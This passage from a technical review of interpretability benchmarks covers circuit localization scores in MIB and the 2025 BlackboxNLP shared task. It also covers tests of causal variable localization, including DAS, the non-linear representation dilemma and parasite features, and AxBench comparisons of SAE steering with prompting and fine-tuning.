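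EAP-IG-inputs does not always score best on CPR. On the colour questions, NAP-IG beat it by 1.87 to 1.05 in Llama and narrowly in Gemma-2.

### The 2025 shared task

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, and nearly all of the improvements built on EAP-IG.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, which helps if the methods make different mistakes. Their sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

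On IOI in GPT-2, the hybrid had a CPR of 2.43, the sequential version 2.37 and the parallel version 2.11. Arad and colleagues compare the hybrid's score with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. That baseline comes from the public test set, but its private score is almost the same at 1.89. Exact patching had already reached 2.30 on the public set, so part of the gain comes from bringing a low-compute estimate up to the level of the compute-intensive measurement.

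Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they turn into a circuit. They made three changes:

- Bootstrapping checks whether an edge's sign is stable. An edge can help on some sentences and hurt on others, so the researchers drew many random samples from the training examples, recomputed the scores on each, and dropped edges whose sign kept changing.
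- A fixed share of the circuit goes to the edges with the highest positive scores. The rest goes to the edges with the largest scores of either sign.
- Integer programming, a standard technique for choosing the best combination of yes-or-no options, replaces the greedy search.

A greedy search can miss a high-scoring edge that lies behind a low-scoring one. Suppose a circuit is limited to two edges, and the two edges leading into the output score 3 and 1. Behind the first is an edge that scores 2, and behind the second is an edge that scores 10. The greedy search takes the edge that scores 3 and then the one that scores 2, for a total of 5. Integer programming compares whole circuits, so it takes the edges that score 1 and 10, for a total of 11.

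The team used integer programming with the fixed share of positive edges for CMD, and replaced the fixed share with bootstrapping for CPR. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5, both 0.01 better than EAP-IG-inputs. But on the colour questions in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues don't explain this. The team's CPR on the same questions was good (1.22), so the poor CMD may be due to how it picked edges for CMD rather than to the underlying scores.

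Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output. Patching an edge affects every path through it, while their method removes the effect of only one path. This worked well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, the scores were 0.57 and 0.35, not much better than random.

Nikankin and colleagues covered nine of the 11 combinations, but the other two teams covered only three each. Nobody submitted results for ARC Challenge or for the model with a known circuit. Arad and colleagues did not compare how much computation the methods used. They warn that a missing score doesn't mean a method was too slow, since the team may have lacked graphics cards before the deadline. They see no clear winner, because Nikankin and colleagues' method was strongest on CMD and the hybrid ensemble was strongest on CPR.

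### A large jump in CPR

The biggest change came in September 2026. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, presented a mask-learning method, MAttr, that took first place on MIB's leaderboard. Its average CPR on the private test set was 5.6, and the runner-up's was 1.95. MAttr led on every combination of model and task, by between 46% and 343%. (The team includes all three creators of *CausalGym*.)

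Earlier mask methods train for one circuit size at a time. MAttr trains a single ranking for all sizes:

1. It starts every edge with a score of 0.
2. At each step it picks a random circuit size $k$ and a pair of inputs.
3. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, and blends each edge's original and counterfactual signals in those proportions.
4. It adjusts the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

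The weight of edge $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $s_i$ is the edge's score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the weights add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a circuit of size 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a circuit of size 2. Raising $k$ raises every weight, so each circuit nests inside the next, like the dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE.

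MAttr is closely related to EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues prove that, with the simplest training rule, MAttr's scores after one step are on average a weighted form of integrated gradients. Its improvement over integrated gradients comes from the further steps. In a test on components instead of edges, the full method had an average CPR of 2.06, compared with 1.33 for a version without the learning and 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. For edges, MAttr takes 5,000 backward passes per task, while EAP-IG-inputs takes between 500 and 5,000 and UGS between 7,000 and 114,000.

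The same tests suggest that MIB's five-step baseline was weaker than it needed to be. Using ten steps instead of five raised the average CPR of integrated gradients on components from 0.82 to 1.30, and 30 steps brought no further gain. Taking the gradient at one random point per example did as well as ten steps (1.31), with a fifth of the compute that five steps need. On edges, the extra steps made little difference.

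### How much of the lead is overshoot

On IOI in GPT-2, MAttr's CPR on the validation set was 10.59, so its circuits produce, on average, a logit difference about ten times as large as the model's. This is what MAttr is trained to do, since its training objective, like CPR, rewards a larger logit difference without limit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's published circuits in October 2026, along with their own method, JuntaLearner. They found that most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1, even though they tested components, where MAttr overshoots less than it does with edges. Their figures imply an average CMD (lower is better) of 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner over 12 combinations, counting addition and subtraction separately, compared with about 0.73 for a random ranking. A method can therefore lead the CPR table by a factor of almost three and still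 reproduce the model's behaviour less closely than a random ranking does.

There is still evidence that MAttr picks relevant components. Its rankings for different arithmetic tasks in Llama agree on two attention heads that earlier work also identified, and a ranking learned on one of these tasks often works on another. MAttr's circuits also beat JuntaLearner's on the MIB tasks, even when Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarised faithfulness with their own circuit recognition score, which gives no credit for overshoot.

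Arora and colleagues recognise the problem with CPR and propose another score, compactness. It counts how often a circuit prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one, so a huge preference earns no more than a slight one, and it uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size. Their results for edges on the validation set look quite different on the two scores:

| Method | Average CPR | Average compactness |
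|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| MAttr, default | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MAttr, trained more on small circuits, with a simpler optimiser | 5.89 | 0.94 |

The default version has more than four times the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs but is worse at finding small circuits that give the right answer. The variant in the last row keeps most of the CPR gain and roughly ties with EAP-IG-inputs on compactness. For someone who wants a small circuit that does the task, the improvement over 2025 is therefore much smaller than it looks from the leaderboard.

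JuntaLearner patches whole sets of components together, because when heads are scored one at a time, a backup head can hide the main head's effect. It measures how much of the behaviour disappears and makes the components in the most damaging sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to one in GPT-2 small. Training on shrinking sets did better than training on single heads in all three models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied. On the slowest Llama task, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching of every head, but exact patching was faster on the smaller models. The MIB comparison used a single run without tuning, so JuntaLearner may be able to score higher than it did there.

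### Where the best scores stand

MAttr has the highest CPR, at 5.6. No single method leads on CMD. In the tables by Mueller and colleagues and by Arad and colleagues, the best CMD is 0.04 or lower on seven of the 11 combinations of model and task, including all four for IOI. On the other four, the best scores are 0.06 for the colour questions in Gemma-2 and, for multiple-choice questions in Llama, 0.09 on colours, 0.10 on ARC Easy (on the private test set) and 0.18 on ARC Challenge. Plain EAP, which needs the least compute of the gradient methods, has or shares the best public score on all three of these Llama tasks.

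Some newer papers report CPR and CMD scores that aren't on the same scale as MIB's. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that performs about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, but it reports a CPR of 0.97 for EAP on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.20 in MIB. Its CPR and CMD for EAP on that task add up to 1, as they would if both came from the same circuits and none exceeded the full model's performance. MIB selects separate circuits for each score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows MIB more closely, using its baselines but replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which changes the backward pass to handle nonlinear functions better. When Arora and colleagues tested RelP on components, it averaged a CPR of 0.72, compared with 0.82 for five-step integrated gradients.

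Many CMD scores are close to zero, so the order at the top often depends on differences of 0.01 or 0.02. Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, give a reason not to read much into such small differences. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the signals that the circuit's own components receive, so they may behave differently than in the intact model. To test whether this affects rankings, the researchers made small edits to circuits worked out by hand, including the one for IOI, and compared versions of equal size. The version that reproduced the model's behaviour less well sometimes scored better on faithfulness. The same happened with circuits from automated methods.

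## How does MIB test whether a method has found a concept?

MIB's causal variable localization track tests claims about what information parts of a model hold, whereas a circuit shows only which parts matter for a task. A researcher writes down an algorithm the model might follow, picks one quantity in it, and proposes a place in the model's activations that holds this quantity. MIB then changes the activations at that place and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

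### Swapping the carry

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with two-digit addition. Their hypothesised algorithm is the one children learn at school. For 17 + 25, it adds the ones digits to get 12, writes down the 2 and carries 1, then adds the carry to the tens digits (1 + 2 + 1 = 4) to get 42. For 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to only 7, so the carry is 0.

Suppose the algorithm runs on 17 + 25, but with the carry from 30 + 47. The ones digit is still 2, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the output is 32. If some part of the model's activation holds the carry, copying that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 too. An answer of 42 would mean the swap had no effect on the carry, and 77 would mean it had transferred the whole sum.

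Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but patching usually measures how much an output changes, while this test checks a prediction of the exact output. If an algorithm and a network agree under every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts what the network would do if its internal state were different. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable, so the strict definition also assigns every variable its own part of the network, with no overlap.

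Real models agree with an algorithm only some of the time. MIB therefore reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \big[\, \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b) \,\big]$$

$D$ is a set of pairs of an original input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when the variable $X$ is set to its value on $c$. $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the model's output on $b$ when the features $\Pi$ are set to their values on $c$. The square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. MIB leaves out every pair in which the model answers either input incorrectly when no values are swapped.

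Half of the addition pairs are random. In the other half, the tens digits stay the same but the carry changes. For example, 17 + 75 is paired with 11 + 71, and swapping the carry should change the answer from 92 to 82. About half of the random pairs have the same carry, so a swap that did nothing would still be right on about a quarter of the full set.

The MIB paper defines the carry as 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 10. This is presumably a misprint, because a carry occurs at 10 or more, as in 14 + 26. If the code followed the printed rule, it would mislabel pairs of ones digits that add up to exactly 10, which are 9 of the 100 possible pairs.

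### Variables in the other tasks

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. MIB tests these two variables separately. Suppose the original question lists A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown, and the answer is D. The counterfactual lists P. black, Q. brown, R. gray and S. white, and the answer is Q, the second option. Replacing only the original position with the counterfactual one should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while replacing the letter should make it answer Q.

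This track also includes RAVEL's city data, with country, continent and language as the variables. Half of the prompts test the attribute the swap should change, and the other half test one it should leave unchanged. As in SAEBench's version, a method that changes nothing or changes everything therefore scores about 50%.

For IOI, Mueller and colleagues study only four attention heads in GPT-2 small, which reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. The variables are the identity of that name and its position. The researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the logit difference from these two variables. They then score methods by the squared error between the formula's prediction and the model's actual logit difference after a swap, rather than by IIA, so lower is better.

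### Choosing what to swap

An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and a concept may be spread over many of them. An entrant therefore submits a featurizer, which re-expresses the activation in new coordinates and can convert it back, along with a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. Mueller and colleagues tested five baselines:

- The full vector baseline swaps the whole activation.
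- The neuron baseline keeps the original coordinates and trains a mask to choose which ones to swap.
- The PCA baseline trains the same kind of mask over principal components.
- The SAE baseline trains it over the latents of published SAEs, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 and Llama Scope for Llama.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates themselves.

MIB trains the mask with desiderata-based masking, which resembles the technique SAEBench uses for RAVEL. The training aims to make the model's output after the swap match the algorithm's.

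DAS uses the same reward but doesn't have to choose from a fixed list. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a few random directions at right angles to one another.
2. It takes a pair of inputs and replaces the part of the original activation that lies along those directions with the matching part of the counterfactual activation.
3. It lets the model finish its computation, and compares the output with the algorithm's.
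4. It adjusts the directions to make the algorithm's output more likely, without changing the model's weights.

With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big( (h_c - h_b) \cdot v \big)\, v$$

where $h_b$ is the original activation and $h_c$ the counterfactual one. Take $h_b = (1, 2)$, $h_c = (6, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two activations differ by (5, 0), which is 3 units along $v$, so the new activation is (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). Its component along $v$ now equals the counterfactual's, and its component at right angles to $v$ is unchanged. No neuron mask could make this change, because a mask can only replace the first number, the second or both.

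### What the baselines scored

For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The next table gives the IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four columns are for Gemma-2, and the multiple-choice columns are for the colour questions.

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | RAVEL country | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama |
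|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 57 (67) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 53 (65) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 47 (53) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 49 (56) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 49 (57) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS "consistently achieves the best results." That is nearly true of the layer averages, where DAS leads on 17 of the 18 combinations of model and variable. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2, where both DAS scores are below those of all three masks. No method did well there, and they describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance.

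DAS also leads less often at the best layer. For the answer letter, the full vector equals or beats DAS in every model, because a late enough layer holds little except the answer, so swapping the whole vector transfers it. The answer position is a harder test. The full vector reaches 77 at its best layer, presumably one where the model has computed the position but not yet the letter. Only a method that separates the two can score well in layers that hold both, which is why the full vector's average is so much lower. The averages also include layers where the variable may not be present, so DAS's average of 77 doesn't mean it only partly found the position.

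On IOI, DAS had the lowest error for both variables. It beat neurons only slightly for the position (2.20 against 2.22) and by more for the name's identity (2.08 against 2.35). Mueller and colleagues did not test SAEs on this task.

The carry results have at least two possible explanations, both of which Mueller and colleagues mention. The model may not use a carry, or it may represent one in a form that no set of directions can isolate. They attribute the gap between the two models to how each tokenizes numbers, since a multi-digit number is represented as one token in Llama but split into digits in Gemma-2. Gemma-2 also gets only 65% of the additions right.

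### SAE latents against neurons

The result that attracted the most attention was that raw neurons had a higher layer average than the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on all 16 combinations where Mueller and colleagues tested both. SAE latents should be better units, because neurons tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The gap in layer average was 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice variables but only 1 to 4 on RAVEL. At the best layer, SAEs were one point ahead on three of the 16 combinations.

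Neurons and SAE latents nearly tie on RAVEL, but on some attributes neither method does well. For a city's country in Gemma-2, neurons averaged 53 and SAE latents 49, when doing nothing would score about 50. Both did better on continents, with 66 for neurons and 64 for SAE latents.

The SAEs' poor multiple-choice results are harder to explain away. On answer position, the SAE's best layer scored below the full vector's best layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama, on both the colour questions and ARC Easy. A mask that switched on every latent would swap almost the whole activation, so it should do about as well as the full vector. Either the SAE's reconstruction lost something the model uses, or training failed to find a good mask. Scarce data can't be the whole reason, because the gaps are just as large on ARC Easy, which has about 20 times as many training examples as the colour questions.

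Mueller and colleagues also write that SAE latents did worse "across the board" than everything except the full vector, with one exception for PCA on the colour questions. But in their own averages, SAEs beat PCA on 10 of the 16 combinations and tied on one.

### Is DAS a fair opponent?

DAS learns its directions from the variable being tested, while SAEs are trained without labels for variables such as carries or answer positions. The gap between them therefore partly measures the value of labels. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, find it unsurprising that DAS does better, and call DAS a skyline for methods that learn their features without labels.

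Comparing SAEs with neurons is fairer than comparing them with DAS, because neither SAE features nor neurons are defined using labels, and the same mask training selects among them. MIB's case against SAEs therefore rests mainly on the comparison with neurons, and it applies only to variables that someone has already named. Finding variables that nobody has thought of is one of the main reasons for training an SAE, and DAS can't do that.

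"Skyline" is also a loose term here, because DAS doesn't set an upper limit. The neuron mask beat it on the carry in Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings for any method. Within months of MIB's release, other researchers had beaten DAS by a wide margin on RAVEL.

### Non-linear featurizers

One team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered this track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition. Arad and colleagues report that the team extended DAS in two ways. One version passes the features through a small neural network during training. The other, called orthogonal, uses only tanh, a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1.

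On RAVEL in Llama, both versions raised the average for country from 58 to 70. Doing nothing scores about 50, so the margin over that baseline grew from about 8 points to about 20. The gains were 8 or 9 points for continent and language, and at most 4 points on the colour questions. For the carry, the team submitted only the tanh version, which scored 53 in Llama, compared with 54 for DAS.

The simpler version did as well as the more complex one on RAVEL, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the extra neural network. Arad and colleagues also say this network operates only during training. If so, the featurizer that MIB tests may be closer to an ordinary rotation than the word "non-linear" suggests. They still warn that a flexible featurizer could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

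### A featurizer that can find anything

That warning comes from a proof. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as texts can.
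- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, the proof works because the featurizer can act as a lookup table. Every sum produces a distinct activation, so a sufficiently complicated featurizer can identify 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 from their activations alone. It can then compute the carry itself and assign it to one coordinate, even if the network never computes a carry. When the researcher swaps that coordinate, the featurizer converts the result back into an activation that makes the network answer 32. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

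Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training would find such a function, since a proof that it exists doesn't guarantee this. They used a RevNet, a neural network designed to be invertible, as a non-linear featurizer. In their first task, a small network receives four vectors and decides whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. With a rotation, as in DAS, the intermediate answers were easy to find in early layers and much harder to find in the third. With the RevNet, they were equally easy to find in every layer, so the test could no longer show where the network computes them.

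Sutter and colleagues then replaced the trained network with one whose weights were still random. It couldn't do the task, but the most complex featurizers reached an IIA above 80%, when guessing would give about 50%. However, every featurizer, including the RevNet, stayed near 50% on an algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first vector.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using IOI and Pythia models from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only inner variable was whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer RevNet, the 410-million-parameter model had a nearly perfect IIA before training began and throughout training, though it only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The method also worked, somewhat less well, on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn IOI.

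Rotations gave more sensible results. Their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy when nothing was swapped, which suggests that a rotation can learn a little of the task too. Sutter and colleagues say they're inclined to take the rotation results as support for linear representations, but they can't justify this formally.

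Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older dispute about probes. A complex enough probe can learn to compute a property from an activation even if the model doesn't use that property, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. One remedy was to test how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, much as Arora, Jurafsky and Potts did for DAS in *CausalGym*. For featurizers, Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh accuracy against complexity, with no agreed way to do so.

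### New inputs as a test

The most direct reply comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), developers of causal abstraction who include one of MIB's lead authors. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they accept the theorem and see it as a stronger form of an old argument that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made famous. The argument is that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object can be said to run almost any program.

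Geiger and colleagues don't conclude that the definition is wrong, because a featurizer that passes the test gives real control over the network, even if it is absurdly complicated. But they distinguish a true claim that a network implements an algorithm from a useful explanation of its behaviour, which should predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the mapping. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear methods helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars. They also argued in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

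An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The non-linear featurizer scored poorly when the IOI test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data, because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule about their order. MIB's private test set for IOI also uses new names, so such a featurizer should score poorly on it. But Hirlimann's team submitted nothing for IOI, so their featurizers haven't been tested this way.

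### A carry that the model does not use

Restricting featurizers to linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to MIB's carry task in Llama with a featurizer only slightly more flexible than DAS. It rotates the activation, as DAS does, and then applies a further linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates. This featurizer found the carry with high accuracy, although a plain rotation could not find it.

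The difference lies in how each method reads and writes. In the formula for DAS, the direction $v$ appears twice, once to measure how the two activations differ and once to change the original. The more flexible featurizer can use separate directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big( (h_c - h_b) \cdot r \big)\, w$$

Suppose one direction $r$ separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and an unrelated direction $w$ shifts the model's answer up or down by 10. To replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of one in 18 + 11, the featurizer measures the difference between the two activations along $r$, then moves the activation for 27 + 64 along $w$ until the model answers 81 instead of 91. The swap has the predicted effect even if the model never connects the two directions. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

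They give three pieces of evidence that the carry they found is one:

- The featurizer could use the carry to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible addition algorithm does that.
- Removing the two coordinates left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. The model hardly needs them, although other components might have compensated for the loss.
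- The direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. For a feature the model really does use, whether a subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned.

Sutter and colleagues also made the gender of a subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "The woman next to the counter" led to "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. In another test, they made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model classified its sentiment as positive or negative.

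The sentiment test weakens the reply by Geiger and colleagues. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences appeared in the training data, yet the swap still made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other one. New words test generalisation only mildly, and a more demanding test might still expose the feature. But doing well on unfamiliar inputs is not enough to show that a model uses a variable.

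DAS is better protected against parasite features because it must read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a small difference between inputs into a large change in the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can still produce a parasite feature, but only if the inputs are far apart along the reading direction. In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation made gender control the verb about as well as the more flexible featurizer did, but they don't establish whether the rotation had found a parasite feature.

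This dispute began before MIB. In 2024 Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda warned that a swap can combine a direction the model ignores with a dormant one that affects the output only when someone interferes with it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so involving such a direction doesn't by itself make a result false. Parasite features are harder to defend this way, because their two directions may both be active in normal use but unrelated to each other.

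Sutter and colleagues note that Llama could still represent the carry non-linearly, so these results don't prove that it has none. Mueller and colleagues had hoped that more complex feature spaces would succeed on this task and wrote that beating their baselines would require "genuine progress". But a featurizer with one extra linear step can now get a high IIA without such progress, and we couldn't tell the difference from MIB's score alone.

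## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on shared tasks?

SAEBench can show that a Matryoshka SAE separates concepts better than a TopK SAE, but not that anyone should use either. A well-written prompt or an ordinary classifier might do the job better than even the best SAE design.

SAEBench compares SAEs with a few other methods, but the comparisons are often undemanding. In sparse probing, for instance, it compares SAE latents with single coordinates of the residual stream, which reach 65% accuracy. A classifier that can use all the coordinates does much better, reaching 94% on Pythia-1B, a small open model, according to Karvonen and colleagues. They acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks and say they kept those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria. They also describe sparse probing and feature absorption as diagnostic. That is a good reason to include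 them, since a poor absorption score points to a fault in an SAE, even though nobody needs an SAE to find words that start with S.

MIB compares SAE latents with other units, including plain neurons, which mostly did better than the latents. But it covers only a few concepts. Two studies from early 2025 tested SAEs much more broadly.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 13 other methods at telling whether a text contains a concept (concept detection) and at making a model work a concept into its answers (steering). It used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each.

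The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept has an SAE latent that should represent it. GPT-4o mini then wrote 72 responses that include the concept, and Gemma itself wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most of the other methods learn from these 144 examples, which cost less than a cent per concept. The detection test adds hard cases, in which a related word has a different meaning. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a hard case might mention the card game bridge.

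In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while one that gets 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by ignoring the concept or by repeating "bridge" until the answer makes no sense. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

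The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model about the concept, or tells Gemma to include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices added to the model's weights | – | 0.615 |
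| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with labels | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
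| Word counts | Trains a classifier on word frequencies alone | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was much better than SAEs at steering, and its lead was larger on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both. Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference in means has no such advantage, but it still won 59% of its head-to-head comparisons with SAEs, counting ties as half. At detection, SAEs did worse than even word counts, which don't use the language model.

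SAEs steered better than the linear probe, even though the probe was among the best detectors. Similarly, choosing SAE latents with labelled data raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, so a latent that responds reliably to a concept may have little effect on whether the model expresses it.

The jump in detection also suggests that many of Neuronpedia's descriptions point to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to these descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss abstract ideas. The SAEs for the 2B model were also at a disadvantage because they came from its base version, not the chat version. This probably mattered less, because SAEs did no better on the 9B model.

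### Choosing better latents

Neuronpedia describes a latent based on the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that these texts are a poor guide to steering. In one example, strongly amplifying an early-layer latent that was active on the word "primary" made the model output "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a later-layer latent that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

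To find latents that behave like the "hair" one, they compute an output score. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most, amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the model has become to produce the top-ranked of those tokens. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out latents with low output scores:

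| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it comes from choosing better latents. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before they applied the filter. They suggest this happened because their sample of instructions differed or because the language model's ratings are unstable. They took the other methods' scores from the AxBench paper, so nobody knows whether those would have risen too. The filter also excludes concepts whose latents can't steer, so these don't lower the SAE's average, while LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts.

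Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, worked on the latents' descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's activity predicts each tag. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums but stayed below prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the gain doesn't come only from better labels.

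These concepts differ from AxBench's, however, and seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the difference to the simpler labels. Comparing SAEs on common topics with LoRA on AxBench's more unusual ones favors the SAEs.

Together, the two replies make a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs. For a concept with a suitable latent, an SAE can steer about as well as some kinds of fine-tuning, but SAEs don't match prompting in either reply. Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect this to change, and call steering with latents a form of controlled damage that is more useful in research than in products.

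More recent work looks for better ways to pick latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, across several tasks and steering methods. It suggests also considering latents that point in similar directions because a feature has split between them. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the SAE's weights partly predict which latents will need stronger steering. They looked at how close other latents' directions are to a latent's own. The rank correlation between this closeness and the required steering strength was at most about 0.55 in magnitude, and it weakened in deep layers.

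### Probing with 113 datasets

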